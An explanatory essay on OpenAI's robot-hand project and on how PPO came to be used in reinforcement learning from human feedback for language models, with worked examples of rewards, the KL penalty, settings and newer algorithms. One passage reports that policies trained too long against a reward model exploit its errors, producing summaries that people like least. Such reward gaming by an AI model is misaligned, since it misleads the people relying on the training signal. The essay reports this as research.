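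Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, acknowledged that results without sensors were weaker. He blamed the vision system, which he said should be possible to improve. Marcus then wrote that the success rate for the full task without sensors was zero, and Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." The published trials support Marcus. Zaremba may have been thinking of the half scramble or of unpublished attempts, but Wiltz reports no further explanation.

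Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the criticism of the project "bad faith". Marcus replied that it was a matter of facts. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to presenting it mainly through "weapons-grade press releases". Liang and Kurenkov noted in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that OpenAI had shown the work to journalists before most researchers could see it, so news articles appeared on the day of the announcement.

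### Whether the method was general

Roboticists were more concerned about OpenAI's claim that the result was a step towards general-purpose robots. Marcin Andrychowicz, a member of the team, told MIT Technology Review that few rigid objects are more complicated than a Rubik's cube. He expected the same approach to work for tasks with several objects or soft objects, and to lead to widespread adoption of robots.

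Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan agreed that turning the faces of a cube is much harder than turning a block. But he considered the two projects isolated tasks that shared some components, each needing "a huge amount of engineering". He also doubted that anyone could simulate all the variations a robot would meet in ordinary life, such as the different mops, spills and floors involved in cleaning. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, who had been amazed by the block result, objected to learning each skill from scratch, since a person learning to whip something with a spoon doesn't have to relearn how to control an arm.

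OpenAI's experience supports Berenson. After the hand could turn a block, the team needed another 14 months to get it to handle a Rubik's cube, and they trained a separate policy for each object. The projects did share training code and much of their method, which is some evidence of generality, but limited.

A robot hand could also learn some skills without thousands of years of simulated experience. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, four researchers at Google Brain had trained a Shadow Hand to move two balls around in its palm. Their system learned a model of the movements from a few hours of practice on the real hand and used the model to plan. The ball task was probably easier than the cube.

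### OpenAI's robotics team after 2019

In October 2020, a year after the Rubik's cube result, OpenAI decided to stop its robotics research. The decision became public in July 2021, when Zaremba discussed it on a podcast and gave a lack of data as the main reason. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, the company added that reinforcement learning with human feedback was producing faster progress.

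In an interview excerpt published in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), Zaremba said he still believed quite strongly in the method as a way to build robots. But OpenAI's aim was artificial general intelligence, and he thought some components were missing for that. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and self-generated data. By 2021, according to Analytics India Magazine, he believed that training a model on existing data first offered "100x cheaper IQ points". He thought robotics might become worthwhile again once there were powerful video models, which needed far more computing power than text models.

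The team complained of a lack of data even though it had generated 13,000 years of experience. All of that experience was of one hand and one cube, and a new task would have required a new simulation. Text written by people covers an enormous range of subjects without anyone having to build a simulator for each.

OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024 with a different plan. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, found job listings for a team in San Francisco that would train multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text, for use in other companies' robots. The new team would therefore start from models trained on large amounts of existing data, as Zaremba had recommended.

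Research on robot hands has also moved toward using human data, and most of the 2025 methods in Abuelsamen's survey learned from human demonstrations. Training in simulation has spread to other tasks, as Andrychowicz expected, but many researchers now combine it with human data, which OpenAI's project did not use.

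## How OpenAI came to use PPO for human feedback

The published record suggests that OpenAI used PPO for language models because it was already the company's standard algorithm, rather than because of its success with Dota 2 and the robot hand. PPO was the standard by July 2017, before either project had produced its main results, and the first OpenAI team to train language models with it took the code from a public library. The game and robot projects contributed staff and probably some confidence in large-scale reinforcement learning. When OpenAI explained in 2021 why it had stopped its robotics research, it said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also used PPO, was progressing faster.

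### How human judgements become a reward

OpenAI could write a formula for progress in Dota 2, but nobody can write one for a helpful answer. People can, however, usually say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF turns those preferences into a reward. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. Their model, InstructGPT, preceded ChatGPT. They trained it in three steps:

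1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairs to learn from.
3. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

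The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A difference of 1 means a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 means 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared this to Elo ratings in chess, which also turn a difference in ratings into a chance of winning.

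A policy can exploit errors in the reward model, much as the hide-and-seek agents exploited errors in their simulator. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that a little training against the reward model improved a model's summaries. With much more training the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model preferred the ones that people liked least. OpenAI's language-model teams therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward:

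$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the model in training, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that is 100 times as likely under π as under ρ loses 0.46 points.

### The algorithm in each paper

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published their paper in June 2017, a month before PPO appeared. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

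"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) stated that its method could use any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the task. It favored policy-gradient methods because they had previously coped with changing rewards, and here the reward changed as the reward model learned alongside the agent. The simulated robots were trained with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which PPO later simplified. The Atari agents were trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which, like PPO, uses a value network but does not have PPO's clipping.

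PPO first appeared in the series two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize articles and online posts. They didn't explain why they used PPO.

Their results were mixed. On the style tasks, people preferred text from models trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original model's text at least 86% of the time. The summarizing models mostly copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues thought the main limit was the quality of the human judgements, which they had found hard to control while collecting them during training.

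Stiennon and colleagues therefore switched to collecting judgements in large batches between training runs and working closely with the people who made them. They kept PPO, with some modifications. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

Ouyang and colleagues said they were again following Stiennon and colleagues in using PPO. Contractors working for Ouyang's team preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

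| Paper | What it trained | Algorithm | Reason given for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, June 2017 | Simulated robots and Atari players | TRPO and A2C | Policy-gradient methods can cope with a changing reward |
| Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | GPT-2 | PPO | None |
| Stiennon and colleagues, September 2020 | Models like GPT-3, up to 6.7 billion parameters | PPO | None, but the approach follows Ziegler and colleagues |
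| Ouyang and colleagues, March 2022 | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters | PPO | Follows Stiennon and colleagues |

OpenAI kept using policy-gradient methods even though the reason given for them in 2017, that the reward model changed during training, mostly no longer applied by 2020. Ziegler and colleagues still retrained the reward model during some of their runs, but they concluded that it would be better to keep it fixed while PPO trained the policy, and the later teams worked in batches.

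### Shared code and staff

The clearest evidence about the origin of the language-model work is in the 2019 paper, where Ziegler and colleagues write that they used the "PPO2" version of the algorithm from OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of reinforcement learning programs from 2017. They did not take it from Rapid. It is unknown whether the 2020 and 2022 teams borrowed any code from Rapid.

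Baselines did share contributors with the large projects, however. Its ten listed authors include Szymon Sidor and Christopher Hesse from the Dota 2 team and Matthias Plappert from the robot-hand team, as well as John Schulman and Alec Radford, who had helped write the PPO paper.

Ziegler and colleagues published five months after OpenAI Five beat OG but cited nothing from the Dota 2 project, so the citations don't support an influence from it. The full Dota 2 paper came out three months later, too late for them to cite, but OpenAI had already described the system in several posts.

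The author lists are also separate. Nobody who signed the Dota 2 paper signed any of the four human-feedback papers. The connections appear in the acknowledgements and in the author lists of related work:

| Person | Role in PPO, Dota 2 or the robot hand | Role in the human-feedback papers |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | First author of the PPO paper | Author in 2022 |
| Alec Radford | Author of the PPO paper; advised and play-tested for the Dota 2 team | Author in 2019 and 2020; thanked in 2022 |
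| Paul Christiano | Thanked for technical discussions in the Dota 2 paper | Author of all four |
| Dario Amodei | Author of the study that measured the gradient noise scale in Dota 2 | Author in 2017, 2019 and 2020 |
| Peter Welinder | Author of the Rubik's cube paper | Author in 2022 |
| Scott Gray | Helped develop OpenAI Five | Thanked in 2019 for help with low-precision training and in 2020 for fast GPU programs |
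| Christopher Hesse | Helped build the one-against-one Dota 2 system | Thanked in 2020 and 2022 for work on infrastructure |
| Brooke Chan, Michael Petrov and Greg Brockman | Helped develop OpenAI Five | Thanked in 2022 for work on infrastructure |

Hesse and Schulman also helped write the WebGPT paper, which describes training GPT-3 with human feedback to answer questions using the internet. TalkRL, a podcast on reinforcement learning, lists the paper among the references for its interview with Schulman.

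Dota 2 engineers clearly helped build the systems that trained OpenAI's language models. But the acknowledgements thank them for work on machines and fast code, which a language-model project would have needed with any algorithm. Berner and colleagues don't say what they discussed with Christiano and Radford, who may have been advising the Dota 2 team rather than learning from it. Filip Wolski also went from PPO to Dota 2. Wolski helped write the PPO paper in 2017 and later helped develop OpenAI Five, but is not listed among the people who built the earlier one-against-one system.

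### Statements by OpenAI's researchers

Ilya Sutskever has made the most direct claim of influence. According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, in March 2023 that reinforcement learning from Dota had turned into reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that combining it with the GPT models had produced ChatGPT.

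Sutskever was in a good position to know, since he was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist and had co-written the Dota 2 paper. But he was summing up several years of work in a sentence, and he was agreeing with Huang, who had just suggested that some of OpenAI's apparent detours had led to ChatGPT. He also didn't say what had passed from one project to the other, which could have been the algorithm, the code, the engineers or simply the belief that reinforcement learning was worth a large investment. His remark is good evidence that OpenAI's leadership saw the two efforts as one line of work, but it does little to explain why a team in 2019 picked PPO.

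An earlier interview supports the idea that Dota 2 gave OpenAI's leaders confidence. Sutskever spoke at an Nvidia engineering conference shortly after OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International in August 2018. Martin's *Reinforcement Learning ‘Really Works’ for AI Against Pro Gamers, OpenAI Trailblazer Says* takes its headline from his verdict. Despite the losses, he was evidently impressed by how far the method had come.

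In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Sidor said that most of the work on Dota 2 was engineering, and that the fastest way to improve results was usually to scale up algorithms the team had already implemented. He considered a good engineer much more valuable to the team than someone who spent months building exotic models. This experience may have inclined OpenAI to reuse PPO for its next problem instead of looking for a new algorithm, but the human-feedback teams have not cited Sidor's advice as a reason for their choice.

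Schulman is the most direct link between PPO and ChatGPT. Manke, who interviewed him for UC Berkeley, writes that he led the reinforcement learning team that developed the chatbot. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him in 2024 as the leader of ChatGPT's creation and an author of PPO. Since Schulman was PPO's main inventor, his team's use of it is unsurprising. But he was not an author of the 2019 or 2020 papers, so his leadership better explains why OpenAI kept PPO than why it first chose it. Radford, who helped write the PPO paper and both of those papers, is a more likely link to the original choice.

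### PPO as the default

When OpenAI released PPO in July 2017, it wrote that PPO had become "the default reinforcement learning algorithm at OpenAI" because it was easy to use and performed well. This was a few weeks before the one-against-one bot beat Dendi, about a year before the robot hand turned its block and nearly two years before the match against OG. A researcher at the company who needed a policy-gradient method in 2019 could have used the PPO implementation in Baselines and asked its inventors for help.

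PPO was also the obvious successor to TRPO and advantage actor-critic, the two algorithms used in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 human-feedback paper. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO as a simpler alternative to TRPO, and Berner and colleagues describe it as a variant of advantage actor-critic. Someone updating the 2017 method could have replaced both algorithms with PPO without needing the example of Dota 2.

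PPO may have become OpenAI's default algorithm partly because of Dota 2. OpenAI had been training agents on the game since at least March 2017, and of the algorithms the team tried, PPO was the first to show any progress. Dota 2 and the robot hand may also have encouraged OpenAI to keep using PPO after 2017. If it had failed on both, OpenAI might have had a different default by 2019. This is a reasonable guess based only on the order of events.

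Training language models also didn't require PPO to handle very long tasks, as it had in Dota 2, where a game took 20,000 decisions. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries were at most 48 tokens long, and Ouyang and colleagues treated each answer as a complete episode that ended with a single score. Berner and colleagues predicted in their conclusion that their methods would work for any continuous contest between two teams that could run in parallel simulations, a category that doesn't include writing summaries.

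The early language-model work also didn't need a system as large as Rapid. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that reinforcement learning for their largest model took about 320 GPU-days. Rerun used 1,024 GPUs for 55 days, or about 56,000 GPU-days, not counting the CPUs that played the games. The GPUs may have been of different types, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The language models were large because of their earlier training on text, not because of RLHF. GPT-2 already had almost five times as many parameters as OpenAI Five.

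### The KL penalty and the alternatives

The KL penalty came from outside the Dota 2 and robot-hand projects. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. credit it to Natasha Jaques and co-authors, who had used it in 2017 and 2019 to keep sequence-generating models, including chatbots, close to their original behaviour. Jaques's work shaped the reward that OpenAI used for language models, but it can't explain the choice of PPO, because she and her co-authors had combined the penalty with a modified form of Q-learning.

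That substitution suggests that the team already preferred PPO. It may also have lacked a clearly better option, but the evidence for this is thin, because none of the three language-model papers compares PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm. Ziegler and colleagues did compare PPO with a theoretical optimum, using a test reward that measured how positive a text was. For this reward, they could calculate the best possible score for a given amount of drift from the original model. After 2 million practice texts, PPO was still well short of that score, but longer training closed most of the gap, so PPO was good enough for the task.

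Other methods were available, including REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method from the early 1990s. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists it with PPO among the algorithms that popularized RLHF for language models. In some experiments, Stiennon and colleagues instead generated many summaries of the same post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This is easy to do and requires no further training, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

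Ouyang and colleagues named several methods that might work better than PPO. One was expert iteration, in which a model searches for better answers than it would normally give and then learns to imitate them. Another was to imitate only a chosen part of the comparison data. They used PPO, which had worked twice before, and their open questions were mostly about whose preferences a model should follow and how to collect them.

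The most likely history is that PPO became OpenAI's default in 2017, Ziegler and colleagues used that default in 2019, and each later team built on the one before. The Dota 2 project may have strengthened the default, and some of the engineers certainly learned from working on it, but the documents contain no sign that anyone chose PPO for language models because of Dota 2.

### From Dota 2 to reasoning models

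The link to OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, comes more from people and the lesson about scale than from PPO. Berner and colleagues credit Jakub Pachocki and Sidor with setting the research direction throughout the Dota 2 project. The two also wrote the first version of Rapid to show the benefits of large-scale computing in reinforcement learning.

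OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. At least four of the project leaders listed in its credits had worked on OpenAI's large PPO experiments: Pachocki, Sidor, Wojciech Zaremba and Jerry Tworek. Zaremba and Tworek had both worked on the Rubik's cube project.

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reported that the model kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had drawn much the same conclusion from Dota 2 in 2019, but the announcement doesn't mention Dota 2 or name the algorithm that trained o1. The two projects' shared leadership makes it plausible that Dota 2 encouraged OpenAI to try large-scale reinforcement learning again, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained o1 with PPO.

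## Which PPO settings carried over to language models

OpenAI's language-model teams kept PPO's clip range of 0.2 and, in the papers that report it, GAE's λ of 0.95. They changed or dropped most other settings, mainly because they started from a trained model and because a reply is far shorter than a game of Dota 2.

The table compares five projects. The 2019 column covers the GPT-2 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, and the 2020 column covers the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues. Some details of the 2019 code come from Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), in which Shengyi Huang and two co-authors replicated that code.

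| Setting | OpenAI Five | Robot hand (block, 2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | Summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Not given | 0.2 | Kept |
| GAE λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | Library default | 0.95 | Not given | Kept |
| Discount γ | 0.998 to 0.9998 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Dropped |
| Batch size | 1 to 3 million steps | 204,800 steps | 1,024 or 512 replies | 512 or 256 replies | 512 replies, in 8 parts | Much smaller |
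| Passes over the data | About 1 (0.8 to 2.7) | About 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | Varied |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01, falling to 0.001 | 0.01 | None listed | None listed | None listed | Replaced by the KL penalty |
| KL penalty β | None | None | Fixed or adjusted | 0.05 | 0.02 | Added |
| Reward scaling | Divided by running standard deviation | Value targets only | Mean 0, variance 1 | Human summaries average 0 | Human examples average 0 | Changed |
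| Advantage normalization | Not given | In each minibatch | In each minibatch | Not given | Not given | Kept in 2019 |
| Value network | Mostly shared with the policy | Separate | Shared with the policy | Separate | Separate | Changed |
| Value network's starting weights | Random | Random | Language model, output layer at 0 | Reward model | Reward model | Changed |
| Policy's starting weights | Random | Random | GPT-2 | Model trained on human summaries | GPT-3 trained on human examples | Changed |

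The robot hand's batch size and number of passes can be calculated from settings that Andrychowicz and colleagues published. Each of their eight GPUs collected 800,000 steps, then made 60 updates using 25,600 steps per update.

### A reply as an episode

When PPO trains a language model, the model is the policy and each token it writes is an action. The state is the prompt plus the reply so far, and one reply is an episode. The model has access to the full state, and only the choice of token is random, since each chosen token is simply added to the text.

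The reward model scores the whole reply once, at the end. The KL penalty can apply at every token, because the log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose someone asks how to avoid being late and the model answers "Take an earlier train", with each word as one token. The reward model gives the reply 1.0, and β is 0.1. The value column shows the value network's prediction just before each token.

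| Token | Probability in the starting model | Probability in the policy | Log of the ratio | Reward | Value | One-step error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| an | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.31 |
| earlier | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| train | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.00 − 0.04 = 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

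The rewards add up to 0.84, which is the score minus a total penalty of 0.16. This example subtracts the KL term from the reward, as the formula of Ziegler and colleagues does, although the written example in Hugging Face's post adds it. GAE works backwards from the last token with λ = 0.95 and no discount. The advantage of "earlier" is its own error plus 0.95 times the advantage of "train", or 0.26 + 0.95 × 0.16 = 0.41.

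"Earlier" has the largest penalty, but it also has the largest advantage because the predicted reward doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 after the word was added. PPO therefore raises its probability the most.

Clipping compares the policy with the version that generated the reply, so it removes the incentive to raise the probability of "earlier" above 0.24 in this round. The next round can start from 0.24 and go higher. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the starting model, so it keeps growing as the probability rises over successive rounds.

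The 2019 code also subtracted the average advantage in each minibatch and divided by the standard deviation. If the average were 0.2, the advantage of "train" would become negative, and training would lower its probability even though the reply was good.

### The settings that stayed the same

A clip range of 0.2 had already done best in the 2017 PPO paper, and Ziegler and colleagues used the defaults in OpenAI Baselines for most settings, so the matching clip ranges are no evidence that OpenAI carried a lesson over from Dota 2. Ziegler and colleagues' code also clipped changes in the value predictions, as the Baselines version of PPO did.

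The same λ spans roughly 20 steps, which was a brief moment in Dota 2 but is most of a 24-token reply. In a reply that short, the prediction error at the last token has a weight of 31% in the first token's advantage. In a 1,000-token reply that weight is almost zero, so early tokens get credit only through the value network, as early moves did in Dota 2.

### Discount, batch size and passes over the data

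The RLHF Book argues that there is no good reason to discount the credit given to early tokens, because a single score applies to the whole reply. Discounting hardly matters for short replies. With the robot hand's discount of 0.998, the first token would lose less than 5% of its credit for the final score in a 24-token reply, but 86% in a 1,000-token reply. The book suggests that discounting may become useful again for models that take many separate actions, such as running code and browsing the web.

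The batches were also much smaller. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, each batch had 1,024 replies of 24 tokens, or about 25,000 actions, a fortieth of OpenAI Five's smallest batch. The whole run used 2 million replies, or 48 million tokens, while Rerun's first 54,000 versions processed about 1.7 trillion time steps. The style tasks needed less data because GPT-2 could already write and because short episodes make it easier to tell which actions helped, not because PPO had become thousands of times more efficient.

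The language-model teams of 2019 and 2020 made four passes over every batch, even though reusing samples had slowed learning in Dota 2. Lower learning rates may have made this safer. Ziegler and colleagues started at 1.41 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for the style tasks, compared with 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for Rerun, the retrained Dota 2 agent, and 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for the robot hand's block task.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI went back to a single pass over each batch. This resembles OpenAI Five's target of using each sample about once, but OpenAI did not link the two. Even with one pass, OpenAI made eight updates per batch, each with a different eighth of the data, whereas Ziegler and colleagues made four, each with the whole batch.

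### The pretrained start and the KL penalty

Although GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is within the range of actions available at an average step of Dota 2, the language-model teams did not need exploration aids like the random changes to Roshan's health. Their models were pretrained and wrote sensible, varied replies from the start, so ordinary random sampling provided most of the exploration that PPO needs. A policy with random weights would almost never have written a sentence, so there would have been nothing worth rewarding.

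Human-feedback projects had to protect what the language model already knew. An agent that starts from random weights has no earlier knowledge to lose, and a game's rules still determine the right reward however strangely it plays. A reward model, however, is reliable only for text similar to its training data. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty kept the policy within that range and took the place of an entropy bonus. In the style tasks, human judges rated only the style of the text, so the penalty also served to keep it coherent and on topic.

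The penalty literally contains an entropy bonus. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the KL term in the reward is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\,S(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \rho(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *S*(π) is the entropy of the policy's replies. The last term favours text to which the starting model ρ assigns high probability. The KL penalty therefore encourages variety among plausible replies, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus rewards all variety equally, including nonsense.

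Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the starting model. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β after every batch:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

In the code for the style tasks, β started at 0.15 and the target KL was 6. At a KL of 6, a typical reply is about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. If the measured KL were 9, the error would be 0.5, which the formula limits to 0.2, so β would rise by 2% to 0.153.

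Stiennon and colleagues used a fixed β, and its value strongly affected how far the policy moved from the starting model. In three runs with the same reward model, the final distance was 3.8 with β = 0.10, 9.4 with 0.07 and 19.0 with 0.05, so halving β let the policy move five times as far. By comparison, choosing the best of 512 summaries from the starting model gives a distance of 5.2. β was one of the settings that mattered most for language models, and it had no counterpart in the Dota 2 or robot-hand training.

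The KL penalty did not stop early InstructGPT models from getting worse at some public language tests, including SQuAD and DROP, so OpenAI added gradients from GPT-3's original training text to the PPO gradients. OpenAI Five had guarded against forgetting in a different way, by playing some of its training games against past versions of itself.

### Why the value network became separate

In both OpenAI Five and the 2019 language models, the policy and value function shared most of one network. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks because they found that early updates to a shared value function could partly destroy the pretrained policy. This problem can't arise when the policy and value function both start from random weights.

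The robot hand's value network was separate for a different reason. It received information hidden from the policy, whereas the language models' policy and value networks received the same text.

Stiennon and colleagues initialized the value network from the reward model, which was already trained to score summaries. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT. Its value network had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because reward models of the larger size were less stable to train and would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

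### Replicating the 2019 code

Huang and his co-authors rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 TensorFlow program in PyTorch, a newer software library. On the two style tasks, the new version's learning curves were nearly identical to the original's. Part of OpenAI's data was missing or corrupted, so the researchers used similar public datasets.

The most surprising obstacle was Adam, the optimizer in all these projects. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, plus a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. The estimate starts at 0, so it is too low at first. TensorFlow and PyTorch both correct for this, but PyTorch's correction also shrinks the effect of the constant. With Adam's usual settings, the effective constant on the first update is about 32 times smaller in PyTorch than in TensorFlow, so PyTorch takes larger steps early in training.

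Huang and his co-authors recorded data from the original program and compared the first two epochs of training:

| Measure | Original code in TensorFlow | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's version of Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratios outside the clip range | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
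| Approximate KL from the initial policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

The clip range was 0.2 in every case, so clipping did not stop a ratio from reaching 1.81. In the original code, clipping affected fewer than one token in 200 during this period. Early updates stayed small mainly because of the low learning rate and Adam's constant.

The difference between the libraries hardly affected the smallest GPT-2 model, but it caused sudden jumps in KL in the largest one, up to 17.5 in one run. Someone who correctly copied every setting from the 2019 paper into PyTorch could therefore still get less stable training.

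Hugging Face also documents the starting weights of the networks' new output layers. The value layer's weights were all 0, so every initial prediction was 0 and the first advantages depended only on the rewards. The reward layer's weights were small random numbers with a standard deviation of 1/√(*d* + 1) for a network of width *d*. Huang and his co-authors think Stiennon and colleagues' figure of 1/(*d* + 1) is a typing error. The two figures agree if the second is a variance, as it would be in the usual notation. The replication matched these choices but did not test alternatives, so it doesn't show how much they matter.

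Some small details did affect training. OpenAI sampled text at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. In an informal test during the replication, leaving out the same temperature adjustment when calculating probabilities made KL rise faster and performance fall.

The replication did not cover summarization, where a run took almost four days and the results were brittle. The reward rose, but the model did not learn to copy useful sentences as OpenAI's had. The inherited recipe is therefore reproducible for short continuations in a given style, the easiest of OpenAI's language tasks.

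### Training without a value network

A value network for text is another large model that has to be stored in memory and trained. Having the language model answer the same prompt several times is a simpler way to find out how well the policy usually does. Doing this in Dota 2 would have meant playing many games from the same position.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each reply's reward with the average for the other replies to the same prompt. Suppose four replies score 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and there is no KL penalty. The advantage of the best reply is

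$$1.0 - \frac{0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2}{3} = 0.53$$

Every token in that reply gets the same advantage, so in the train example, "earlier" would no longer get more credit than "an". Leaving a reply's own score out of the average keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

GRPO, introduced by DeepSeek, subtracts the average of all four scores and divides by their standard deviation, so the best reply's advantage is (1.0 − 0.6)/0.32, or about 1.3. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which gives 0.4. RLOO's 0.53 is 4/3 of that, so the advantages in Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only by a constant factor. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but usually puts the KL penalty in the training objective instead of the reward.

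Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A correct answer has an advantage of 2.6 if it is the only one in a group of eight, but only 1 if four of the eight are correct. This can help a model learn from a rare success on a hard problem, but it also gives extra weight to problems the model has almost mastered.

The RLHF Book reports that REINFORCE-style methods, which need less memory and no GAE, have shown promise in several research projects, and that GRPO is especially popular for reasoning tasks. It also says that many of these algorithms can be tuned to suit the task, and that the data matters more than the choice of algorithm.

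In Wei and colleagues' comparison, PPO's value network was an advantage when batches were small and episodes were long. A value network seems unnecessary when replies are short, each reply gets a single score, and it is practical to sample many replies to each prompt. The case for dropping it is weaker for agents that perform hundreds of actions in one attempt.

### What training kept in 2025 and 2026

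Much of the newer work keeps PPO's basic update, which raises or lowers token probabilities according to an advantage, and usually keeps the probability ratio that corrects for older data. Many reasoning systems have dropped both the value network and the KL penalty. They often use a checker that marks answers right or wrong, which is probably safer than a reward model when the policy moves far from its starting point.

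The evidence on clipping is mixed. If a system makes only one update on each batch of fresh data, clipping does nothing and PPO becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method. The RLHF Book describes one to four updates per batch as common practice. With more than one update, clipping can prevent large changes to the policy, but it also discards the gradient from some tokens.

Rare tokens suffer most. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches PPO's upper limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.90 can never reach it, because its ratio can't exceed 1.11. If the rare token begins an important reasoning step, PPO may be slow to learn it. The table shows default settings for PPO and some newer methods:

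| Method | Ratio calculated for | Allowed range | What happens outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Each token | 0.8 to 1.2 | No gradient if the change was in the intended direction |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | Each token | 0.8 to 1.28 | Same as PPO |
| GSPO, another variant | The whole reply, averaged per token | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | Same as PPO, but for the whole reply |
| CISPO | Each token | 0 to 2 | The ratio stays at the limit and the token still counts |
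| IcePop | Each token | 0.5 to 5 | The token does not count |

GSPO's range looks extremely narrow only because it applies to an average across tokens. For a 1,000-token reply, it lets the total probability fall to about 0.74 times its old value or rise to 1.49 times. PPO can allow a far larger total change, since each token's probability may change by up to 20%.

GSPO and CISPO came out of work on very large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and whose token ratios can be erratic. Both methods have been studied less in smaller models, where they may also help less. No single clipping range has replaced 0.2.

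Replies also vary in length, so training requires a rule for weighting their tokens. OpenAI Five did not need one because every sample contained 16 decisions. Standard GRPO gives each reply the same total weight, so each token has a weight of 0.25 in a 4-token reply and 0.14 in a 7-token reply. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker correction per token than short ones, which can encourage needlessly long reasoning. DAPO instead gives every token in the batch the same weight.

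Another correction accounts for large systems generating text with one program and training with another. The two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters. A common remedy is to multiply each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's, up to a limit such as 2. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the generator gave it 0.02, the ratio is 2.5, which the limit reduces to 2.

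A newer method, score centering, removes a bias that this mismatch causes. Suppose the trainer gives two equally good tokens a probability of 0.5 each, but the generator samples them 60% and 40% of the time. If both have the same positive advantage, training reinforces the first token more often and increasingly favours it, although it is no better. Score centering subtracts the average push that the generator's samples would produce, which leaves only the effect of differences in reward. The book says that many leading laboratories have quietly reported using it, but these informal reports do not show how much it helps.
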